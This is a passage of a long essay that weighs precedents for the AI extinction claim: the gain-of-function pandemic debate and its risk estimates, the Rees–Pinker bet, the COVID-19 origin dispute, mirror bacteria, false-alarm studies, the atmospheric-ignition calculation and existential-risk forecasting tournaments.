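The possibility of an engineered pandemic became a public controversy in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. At a conference in Malta that September, the virologist Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that his group had produced a form of H5N1 that was contagious among laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion from a different experiment. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that both groups wanted to identify genetic changes that health officials could watch for in wild viruses.

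A US government advisory board recommended against publishing the results because it worried that someone could use the details to make a weapon. In January 2012, the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They defended the work as safe and important but acknowledged "intense public debate". They extended the pause and ended it a year after announcing it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Both groups had published by then.

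*A Plea for Caution* (2012) called the risk of an eventual laboratory release "considerable" and argued that the first wave could kill millions even if a vaccine existed. Defenders of the research could point out that wild strains already carried all the mutations in Fouchier's virus, though no single strain had them all, so a similar virus might have been evolving naturally. The two sides never settled the matter. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, reported that 22 virologists had announced their interest in similar work on H7N9, another deadly bird flu.

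Neither side treated an engineered pandemic as absurd. The case for the experiments depended on the belief that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, since otherwise there would have been little point in learning which mutations to watch for. A virus that could start a pandemic after acquiring those mutations in a chicken could presumably also start one after acquiring them in a laboratory.

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 after setting up a system for reviewing proposals. A warning about engineered pandemics could therefore change policy years before COVID-19, though this doesn't show that the danger was large, since governments respond to public alarm as well as to evidence.

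### How likely was an accident?

In May 2014, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that even a moderately sized program of this research would put many lives at risk. Later that year the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, published an estimate of the risk in the journal mBio. The calculation went roughly like this:

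1. Take the rate of accidental infections in American high-containment laboratories, which was about 0.2% per laboratory per year.
2. Estimate the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak. Models of influenza suggested 5% to 60%.
3. Multiply the two. The chance of a pandemic is then between about 0.01% and 0.1% for each year that one laboratory does the work.

At these rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have between a 1% and a 10% chance of causing a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At an annual risk of 0.1%, each laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per year.

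Fouchier replied in the same journal in 2015 that the infection records were a poor guide to his own laboratory, because they came from many kinds of laboratories working with other pathogens and his had more safeguards. His staff were vaccinated and worked with sealed equipment, and anyone exposed could take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. Fouchier also started with a rate of accidental infections, but he reduced it for each of these precautions. He concluded that a laboratory infection would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years.

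Fouchier's figure amounts to a yearly chance of about 3 in 100 billion, or about once in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the universe's age of about 14 billion years. That chance is more than three million times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

Fouchier was surely right that a laboratory with extra safeguards is safer than average. But lowering the risk estimate separately for each precaution is valid only if the precautions fail independently. If four precautions each independently fail one time in 100, all four fail together one time in 100 million. A single mistake can defeat several of them at once, though. If a sample is mislabeled, for instance, nobody knows to take precautions. The laboratories that received H2N2 in the mail in 2005 had presumably not prepared for a pandemic virus.

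Fouchier's calculation could also be wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that he overlooked something important, and that in this case the true risk is one in 10,000 per year. The overall risk is then at least one in a million per year, about 33,000 times his figure. It is very hard to be sure enough of any argument about human behavior to justify a number as low as his.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate had weaknesses too. It rested on a handful of infections with other pathogens, and the wide range for the second step, 5% to 60%, shows how little anyone knew. But their estimate is much closer to the one in a detailed report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance of this research accidentally causing a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% for the whole United States.

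*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) derives a worldwide estimate from Gryphon's figures by doubling them to include deliberate misuse, then quadrupling them on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year, or one every 125 to 6,250 years. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a review of actual incidents, describes the risk from laboratory accidents as "clear but small".

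Before 2020, experts' estimates of how likely a laboratory-made pandemic was differed by a factor of millions. Fouchier came closest to calling the idea absurd, and a layperson would reasonably have taken his "once in 33 billion years" to mean "never". But the same layperson could have found Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate in the same journal. On January 22, 2020, the day before China locked down Wuhan, Inglesby and Lipsitch were still asking for tighter oversight in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*.

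### The bet between Rees and Pinker

The British astronomer Martin Rees first wrote about these dangers in 2002, when he predicted on Long Bets, a website for public predictions, that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than December 31, 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other* quotes the rest of the terms, which say that casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment and should exclude indirect deaths.

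The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of the bet in 2017, with $400 going to charity. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two wrote together, sets out their reasons. Pinker argued that if an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, the odds are against it. He also thought that few people want senseless destruction and that even fewer of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous pathogen. Rees replied that rare, extreme events account for most of the risk, so a long run of good years can give false confidence. He fervently hoped to lose, and noted that some better-informed colleagues thought a catastrophe even more likely than he did.

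Pinker's first argument resembles the one about machines that Russell heard at conferences, but Pinker used it only to estimate the odds. He agreed that catastrophes of this kind are "unlikely, but not astronomically unlikely", which is consistent with betting against one.

Pinker had the better side of the bet according to the published estimates. The estimated chance of a pandemic from research on enhanced pathogens was 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or about 0.06% to 3% over the four years from 2017 to 2020. Rees could also have won through other events, so his true chance was somewhat higher, but it would have had to be much higher to justify an even bet.

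Then COVID-19 killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome depended on where the virus had come from. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favored a natural origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees agreed at once to wait for better evidence.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win their bet if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that COVID-19 more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. The science writer Matt Ridley checked the list in December 2024 and found that none had taken that position or seemed likely to. In *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) explained that he and Rees had taken the rule from the forecasting site Metaculus, and that "my winning the bet does not resolve the scientific question."

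On those terms the bet should have gone to Pinker when the deadline passed. But he had told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had tilted that way. Pinker therefore thought he probably deserved to lose, so the result is poor evidence about which of them had judged the danger better in 2017.

### The origin of COVID-19

Some scientists were much more dismissive in early 2020. Twenty-seven of them published a statement in The Lancet in February that condemned suggestions of an unnatural origin for the virus as conspiracy theories. In March, five virologists argued in Nature Medicine that the virus was not a laboratory construct, and said they did not find any kind of laboratory origin plausible.

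Many of these early denials were specifically about genetic engineering. In early 2020, Tamay and others posted a question on Metaculus that quoted the biologist Trevor Bedford as disputing a laboratory origin because there was "no evidence whatsoever of genetic engineering that we can find". A correction from July 2021 notes that Bedford's remark counts only against origins that involve genetic modification, not against an accident with a natural virus. People who heard such remarks in 2020 could easily have thought that scientists had ruled out both engineering and an accident.

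Other experts privately took the possibility of a laboratory accident seriously at the time. Global News' *COVID-19 likely leaked from Wuhan lab, reports say Germany’s spies assessed* reported five years later that Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of one at 80% to 90% in 2020. In May 2020, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a US government laboratory, wrote a report about the possibility. According to the campaign group U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, the report helps explain why some government experts thought the idea deserved attention so early.

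The February 2020 statement in The Lancet was too confident, even if COVID-19 turns out to have had a natural origin. Nobody then had the evidence to rule out a laboratory accident, and influenza had probably escaped from vaccine or laboratory work in 1977. But the statement dismissed claims of an unnatural origin as conspiracy theories, which is different from calling them absurd, and the virologists in Nature Medicine gave reasons for favoring a natural origin based on the virus's genome.

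Official bodies still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In January 2025 the CIA judged that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, but it had "low confidence" in this judgment and considered both origins plausible. CBS News reported in *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* that the agency had no new intelligence and had reanalyzed existing intelligence. The US Energy Department had reached the same conclusion two years earlier, also with low confidence, and the FBI's director had said that a leak was most likely.

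In June 2025, a panel of 27 experts advising the WHO concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had come from animals, either directly from bats or through another species (WHO, 2025). The panel could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences or information about safety at the Wuhan laboratories. It separately considered whether the virus had been deliberately manipulated. According to Health Policy Watch, the panel's chair said that scientific and intelligence reports still largely did not support this idea.

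*How Conspiracy Theories About Covid's Origins Are Hampering Our Ability* (allAfrica, 2025), by the scientists who wrote the 2020 Nature Medicine paper, also defends a natural origin. They write that much new evidence has supported it since their 2020 paper, and they deny that officials pressured them.

The Trump administration treats the origin of COVID-19 as settled. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, released documents that her office titled *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. In *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, DiResta (2026) went through the 67 items and found no evidence for that claim, because none of them identifies a virus from US-funded research that became the pandemic virus. DiResta thinks both a laboratory accident and a natural origin remain possible.

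Even if there was a leak, the virus might not have been altered, though Ridley thinks it probably was. He points out that Wuhan scientists had been part of a plan to add a particular genetic feature to bat viruses of this kind, and that the pandemic virus is the only known virus of its kind with this feature. That is a reason for suspicion, but nobody has shown that anyone carried out the plan on a virus that could have become the pandemic one.

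### Why the precedent is weaker than the bomb

The parity reply works only if the skeptic's rule would have rejected a pandemic warning that proved right, and such a warning is hard to find.

The warning about laboratory-origin pandemics probably proved right in 1977 and may have done so again in 2019. But someone who knew the subject before COVID-19 would not have dismissed it as absurd. Influenza researchers had published papers about the 1977 escape, and the US government had suspended funding for certain experiments partly because of the danger of accidents. The warning may well have sounded absurd to people who knew none of this. This partly supports the comparison with AI, since many people who find AI extinction absurd haven't read much about AI either. But people who dismissed the pandemic warning could have corrected their mistake in an afternoon by reading about things that had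 already happened, which nobody could have done for the atomic bomb in 1933.

The warning about engineered pandemics is a better match for the AI extinction claim, because it describes something new. Some people may have rejected the warning as absurd, but it hasn't proved right, so it can't show that they were wrong to reject it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes the related point that well-informed people still disagree about how much to worry about biological attacks that use AI, because none has happened on the scale that people fear.

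The pandemic precedent also poses little problem for skeptics who use the mechanism test. A laboratory-origin pandemic had very probably happened by 1977, so they would have accepted warnings of another. By 2012 researchers had also observed the main steps of an engineered pandemic separately. They had made a dangerous virus more transmissible in mammals, and viruses had escaped from laboratories and spread around the world. In 1933, by contrast, skeptics using the same test would have rejected a warning about nuclear weapons that proved right.

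The history of pandemic research is more useful as an example of how people handle an uncertain danger. Nobody established whether the yearly risk was closer to one in a thousand or one in 33 billion. The US government acted without knowing the probability, as it had when it set up its uranium committee in 1939.

### Doubting both dangers

The parity reply has most force against someone who accepts one strange danger and rejects another for no good reason. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that either engineered pathogens or AI will cause human extinction. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, criticizes the case for extreme biological risk made by Toby Ord, another philosopher. Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in 10 for AI. (An existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects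 as well as extinction.)

Ord argues that as biotechnology gets cheaper, more people become able to make dangerous pathogens, and it becomes more likely that one of them will want to kill everyone. If one person in a million wants to do this, the expected number of people with both the desire and the skills is 0.01 when 10,000 people have the skills, and 10 when ten million do.

Pinker does the same multiplication and finds the result reassuring, because he thinks people who want senseless destruction are unlikely to have the discipline to engineer a pathogen. The calculation also leaves out the chance that someone who wants to kill everyone and can make a dangerous virus would succeed. If nobody could make a virus that kills everyone, it wouldn't matter how many people tried.

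Other people's estimates of this risk also differ widely. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a forecasting tournament in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens was 0.01% among people with strong forecasting records and 1% among experts on biological risk. There were only 14 of these experts, and they may have been more worried than biologists in general because the organizers had recruited experts partly for their work on catastrophic risks.

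Thorstad already rejects extinction from engineered pathogens, or at least thinks the risk is much exaggerated, and no event so far has shown that he is wrong. Pointing out that his standards lead to this conclusion therefore wouldn't persuade him. The atomic bomb isn't much of a counterexample either, since it hasn't caused extinction. Someone who wants to change his mind would need evidence about pathogens or AI.

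### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in Science about mirror bacteria, which nobody had made. The building blocks of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use only left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Chemists have made some mirror-image molecules, but the scientists thought a whole mirror cell was probably at least ten years away.

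The scientists feared that mirror bacteria would escape the defenses that control ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognize many invaders by the shapes of their molecules and might fail to recognize mirror-image molecules. The viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria might also fail to recognize them. If mirror bacteria could also find enough food outside the laboratory, they might spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to make mirror cells themselves, recommended that nobody create such bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that this would be safe.

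80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* uses the case to illustrate how an engineered organism could cause a catastrophe. The case is also evidence that scientists take some dangers seriously before anyone has demonstrated them. A mirror-image bacterium that might kill much of life on earth sounds like science fiction, so the absurdity test would probably reject the warning. A mechanism test that required observations of each step would reject it too, since nobody can infect an animal with a bacterium that doesn't exist. The scientists inferred what such a bacterium would probably do from what they knew about immune systems and ecology, and thought that was enough to justify stopping.

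A skeptic could accept the warning about mirror bacteria and still reject the one about AI. Immunologists can study how the body responds to mirror-image molecules without making a bacterium, whereas researchers have no established theory for predicting what a superintelligent system would do. Stopping work on mirror bacteria would also mean giving up far less than stopping work on AI. Mirror bacteria had no paying customers in 2024, and many of the people best placed to build them were asking that nobody do so. These are good reasons to demand more evidence before restricting AI, but they don't support a general rule against acting on a danger before anyone has demonstrated it.

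## Whether the two precedents are a fair sample

People remember nuclear weapons and laboratory accidents partly because the warnings about them came true, or may have, so these cases are a poor guide to how warnings usually turn out. Both also fall far short of extinction, so even a complete list of similar cases might be little help in judging a claim that everyone could die.

### Warnings that failed

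Many predictions of catastrophe have failed. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in that decade killed far fewer. During the Cold War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that by the end of the twentieth century, unless something unforeseeable happened, humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism or united under one world government. None of these happened. Someone who ignored his argument and assumed that the world would carry on roughly as it was would have made a better forecast.

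Russell's warning is less clearly a false alarm. If fear of nuclear war made governments more careful, warnings like his helped to prevent it. People may also have been lucky. If the chance of a nuclear war before 2000 was 30%, there was still a 70% chance of avoiding one.

The best-documented list of failed warnings is about health and the environment. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for cases in which governments had regulated something that turned out to be harmless. Their study is a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), most of which is about warnings that governments ignored. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed people in universities, industry and campaign groups, and ended up with 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction.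 A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if it met two conditions:

1. Regulators had acted on the suspected risk.
2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the risk was not real.

Only four of the 88 qualified:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided on extra corn planting because it wrongly expected a crop disease, Southern corn leaf blight, to return.
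- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which officials believed caused cancer in people.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs and makes food last longer.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and for another third the evidence was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that regulators had never acted on and precautions that would have created new dangers.

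The swine flu case shows how reasonable a false alarm can look. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix fell ill with a new strain of influenza that resembled the one from 1918, and one of them died. The precedents pointed to an epidemic, since every earlier new strain had caused a major one, and epidemics had come about every eleven years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. President Gerald Ford committed $135 million to vaccines, and about 40 million people received one. The epidemic never came, and the vaccinations caused some deaths.

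A government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. With hindsight, this was the better plan. Officials rejected it because they thought distribution would take too long, and in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the big outbreaks. The false alarm may have prompted the vaccine work suspected of causing the 1977 pandemic.

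### What the four in 88 can't tell us

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. But their figure of four in 88, less than 5%, doesn't measure how often warnings are false, because their sample consists of alleged overreactions. It leaves out warnings that everyone ignored and that turned out to be false, and there might be very many of those. The study does show that people who accuse regulators of overreacting usually can't prove it by a demanding standard.

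The standard also excludes some warnings that were plainly wrong. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, and ten of the twelve authors later withdrew their support for the finding. Hansen and Tickner don't count this as a regulatory false alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but anyone asking how often warnings prove unfounded should count it, especially since many British parents believed the warning and left their children unvaccinated. If all the unsettled cases also proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33.

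Environmental warnings may also be a poor guide to warnings about AI. Most of them concern products that people already use, so researchers can compare people who were exposed with people who weren't, or test the product on animals. Many such warnings would pass a mechanism test that requires only some observed steps. They also don't sound absurd, because people can believe that a sweetener might cause cancer without imagining a new kind of world. And governments that ignore a warning about a chemical can usually change their minds after some people have been harmed, but they couldn't do that after extinction.

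So the study helps answer skeptics who say regulators constantly panic over nothing. But it doesn't measure how often the absurdity test fails, because people would have rejected hardly any of its cases as absurd.

### A rule that is almost always right

Suppose somebody compiled a complete record and found that 999 of every 1,000 absurd-sounding warnings were false. The absurdity test would then be right 99.9% of the time. Alexander's *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022) explains why such a rule can still be useless. In its first example, a security guard at a pillow store hears noises at night and checks for robbers. It is always the wind, so he eventually stops checking.

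If a store guard hears one noise a night and a robber comes once in ten years, dismissing every noise as the wind is right on more than 99.9% of nights, but wrong on the night of the robbery, the only one that matters to his employer. Alexander argues that the store could replace the guard with a rock that had "it's the wind" written on it.

The percentage of correct answers is therefore a bad way to judge a rule for handling warnings. Someone who rejects all 1,000 warnings is right 99.9% of the time but misses the one true warning. Someone who investigates them, identifies the true one and wrongly believes 50 of the others is right only 95% of the time. Which of them does better depends on how much harm the 50 mistakes would do and how bad the one disaster would be.

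In his reply, *Rock is Strong*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that such a rule works in some cases if one only wants an answer that is almost always right. That seems a fair standard for someone deciding whether to read another article about the end of the world, but it is a poor one for a government adviser, whose job is to find the exceptions.

Alexander also worries about people consulting experts who are secretly following the rule. Suppose five experts call AI extinction preposterous, and that an expert who had studied the question would be four times as likely to say this if the claim were false as if it were true. If all five had studied it independently, their verdicts would favor "false" by 4⁵, or 1,024, to one. But if all five are only repeating that predictions of doom never come true, they would have said the same thing either way, and their verdicts add nothing to the rule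 the listener already knew.

This criticism doesn't fit LeCun or Marcus very well, since both give reasons specific to AI. It could fit some people who quote them. It could also fit people on the other side, if a hundred researchers report being worried because they all found the same argument convincing.

### How much should "it sounds absurd" change a probability?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes the disagreement more precise. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

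Take 1,000 warnings, of which 10% are true. Suppose that 60% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones sound absurd.

1. Of the 100 true warnings, 60 sound absurd.
2. Of the 900 false warnings, 810 sound absurd.
3. So 870 warnings sound absurd, and 60 of them, or about 7%, are true.

On these assumptions, learning that a warning sounds absurd lowers the probability that it is correct from 10% to about 7%. That drop justifies slightly more skepticism but is far too small to justify dismissing the warning.

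For sounding absurd to lower the probability that a warning is true from 10% to 0.1%, the odds have to fall from one true warning for every nine false ones to one for every 999. That is a factor of 111, so true warnings would have to sound absurd only 1/111 as often as false ones. If 90% of false warnings sound absurd, only about 0.8% of true ones could, which means practically every danger that turned out to be real would have had to sound sensible beforehand.

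| Starting probability | True warnings that sound absurd | False warnings that sound absurd | Probability after learning that it sounds absurd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 90% | 7% |
| 10% | 5% | 90% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 90% | 0.07% |

The atomic bomb is evidence about the second column, because it was a real danger that sounded absurd to many people. One hand-picked case can't show that the figure is 60%, but it does make 0.8% hard to believe, unless people had to search through a hundred or so true warnings to find it. Even a figure of 5% would make the probability six times as high as 0.1%.

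However, successful warnings provide no evidence about which starting probability in the first column is right. Someone can accept everything defenders say about 1933, start at 0.1% for reasons unrelated to how the claim sounds, and end up at about 0.07%. To change that person's mind, a defender needs either arguments about AI or a record of how often warnings of this kind come true, including the false alarms that defenders leave out.

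False warnings also bear on the third column. The warnings about swine flu and saccharin were false but sounded sensible. If false warnings sound absurd no more often than true ones do, then sounding absurd is not evidence that a warning is false, as in the fourth row. But regulators acted on these two warnings, and presumably they were less likely to act on ones that seemed ridiculous. A list of false warnings that regulators acted on will therefore make false warnings in general look more sensible than they are.

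Someone who arrived at 0.1% partly because AI killing everyone seems outlandish shouldn't lower that estimate again for the same reason.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

A skeptic could object to treating AI extinction as one warning among many, because atomic bombs and escaped viruses have never come close to killing everyone. Fermi's 10%, for instance, was an estimate of the chance that a chain reaction would work, not of the chance of human extinction.

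The closest parallel from the history of nuclear weapons is a worry physicists had while designing the bomb. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how Edward Teller reportedly calculated that a fission bomb might be hot enough to start runaway fusion in the air. Fusion joins light nuclei, which can release energy, as splitting heavy ones does. If nuclei in the air began to fuse and the heat made their neighbors fuse too, the reaction might spread around the planet.

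Teller took the problem to his colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Bethe thought little of the idea. Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, took it very seriously, according to the novelist Pearl Buck. In her account, Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

The physicist Emil Konopinski did the detailed work. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* says that further calculations by Bethe and Teller appeared to confirm his results before the first test in July 1945. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument after the test, in the 1946 Los Alamos report LA-602.

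The question is whether burning air would produce energy faster than it lost it. The calculation went roughly as follows:

1. Identify the most dangerous reaction. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that react can release up to about 17.7 MeV, roughly as much as a split lithium nucleus.
2. Assume the worst about how often this happens. Nobody had measured the rate, so the physicists supposed that nitrogen nuclei would react practically every time they touched.
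3. Work out how fast the energy escapes. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, and hot electrons give it off as radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it leaves without heating anything nearby.
4. Divide the losses by the gains at each temperature. If the result is above one, the fire goes out.

The physicists called this ratio the safety factor. It stayed above one at every temperature, but it shrank as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6. The fire would therefore produce at most about 0.6 units of new energy for each unit it lost.

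The minimum occurs at around 100 billion degrees. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air at least 57 meters in radius to that temperature, because the particles that carry the energy travel about that far before giving it up. This would take as much energy as completely splitting well over a thousand metric tons of uranium. The Hiroshima bomb split less than one kilogram. In a sphere that large, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off more of the electrons' energy. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report as calling this "a further safety factor".

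The real margin was much larger than 1.6, because the physicists had reached that figure by assuming the worst about everything they didn't know. Bethe said in a 1991 interview that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

The report is more careful. It concludes that it would be unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but allows a remote chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way the calculation didn't cover. It adds that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might be a worldwide catastrophe because of the shock and radioactive contamination. The last sentence calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experiments behind it.

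Some of this caution was justified. In 1954 Los Alamos physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, or 2.5 times as much, because they had assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. If the ignition calculation had used best guesses about nitrogen, an error of that size could have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6. Worst-case assumptions protect against this sort of mistake, but not against omitting something entirely.

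Both of the skeptics' rules would have given the right answer about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The idea sounded absurd, and nobody had ever seen nitrogen burn in this way. The physicists still had good reason to check the claim rather than rely on either rule, because the possible harm was unlimited and a few people could do the calculations with pencil, paper and a calculating machine. They did the calculations without stopping the project.

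The ignition calculation is probably the best model the bomb project offers for handling a claim about extinction, but it is hard to copy. The physicists knew what air was made of, and every nitrogen nucleus behaves like every other, so they could put an upper limit on the danger without knowing the exact reaction rate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is "no scientific way" to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Kaveh's argument about logistics has a similar form to the ignition calculation, but Kaveh can't list every method an AI might find, as the physicists could list nitrogen's main reactions.

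It is also uncomfortable that only the people building the bomb could check the calculation, and that the rest of the world had no say in whether a safety factor of 1.6 was enough.

### From a working weapon to extinction

Evidence that a weapon works is not enough to show that it could cause human extinction. Nuclear weapons were shown to work in 1945, but many people who think carefully about them doubt that they could kill everyone.

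The largest attempt to put numbers on this was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022, the source of the estimates for engineered pathogens given earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the tournament brought together 169 participants, including experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They wrote down their reasons, argued in teams and revised their estimates. Because the organizers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers to the long-range questions.

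The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median estimates for the period up to 2100, where "experts" means experts on the danger in question:

| Danger | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
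| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures suggests that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with one AI catastrophe in six. (This is only a rough guide, because the ratio of two medians need not be anybody's actual opinion.)

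According to a Forecasting Research Institute post about the nuclear results, the forecasters doubted nuclear extinction because a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and because some people live in places nobody would bother to bomb, such as the Arctic tundra and remote Pacific islands. RAND, an American research organization, likewise found that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The forecasters disagreed most about nuclear winter. Some expected one even after a war between India and Pakistan, while others doubted that a global war would cause one.

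An AI system trying to kill everyone could search for survivors, which smoke and fallout can't do. This presumably explains some of the difference between one in 54 and one in six. Forecasters who gave low figures for AI replied that the logistics would be extremely difficult, and that such a system would have little reason to devote the considerable resources needed to kill millions of people in remote places.

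These results are awkward for anyone who uses the bomb as a precedent for AI extinction. Almost eighty years after the first working nuclear weapons, the superforecasters put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at less than one in a thousand. Anyone who argues that people are wrong to think AI extinction absurd because they were wrong to think the bomb absurd still has to explain how AI could cause extinction when even the bomb is thought so unlikely to. But the results are also awkward for the mechanism test. Both groups rated extinction from AI as more likely than extinction from nuclear weapons, although only nuclear weapons had a demonstrated way of killing people on a large scale, so they evidently didn't think a demonstration mattered most.

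### How far to trust the forecasts

None of these numbers is strong evidence. Only 13 nuclear experts answered the question about nuclear extinction. The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey, because the organizers feared that discussing how to kill everyone with a virus might inspire someone to try it. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that only seven experts on biological risk completed the final round.

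The sample of experts was also unusual. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Whom one asks can matter as much as which precedents one chooses. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people attending a Harvard event on the subject, and their average answer before it began was 50.5%.

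The wording of a question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million. Experts and superforecasters are probably harder to sway, but nobody tested this in the tournament. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of several hundred.

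Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, even though participants were offered money for good arguments.

It would help to know which group forecasts better in general. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the predictions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what actually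 happened, and the experts 24.6%.

On all the subjects together, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change. That algorithm is more or less Alexander's rock, and it did well for the reason he would expect, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur. Participants who did well on the short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than those who did badly.

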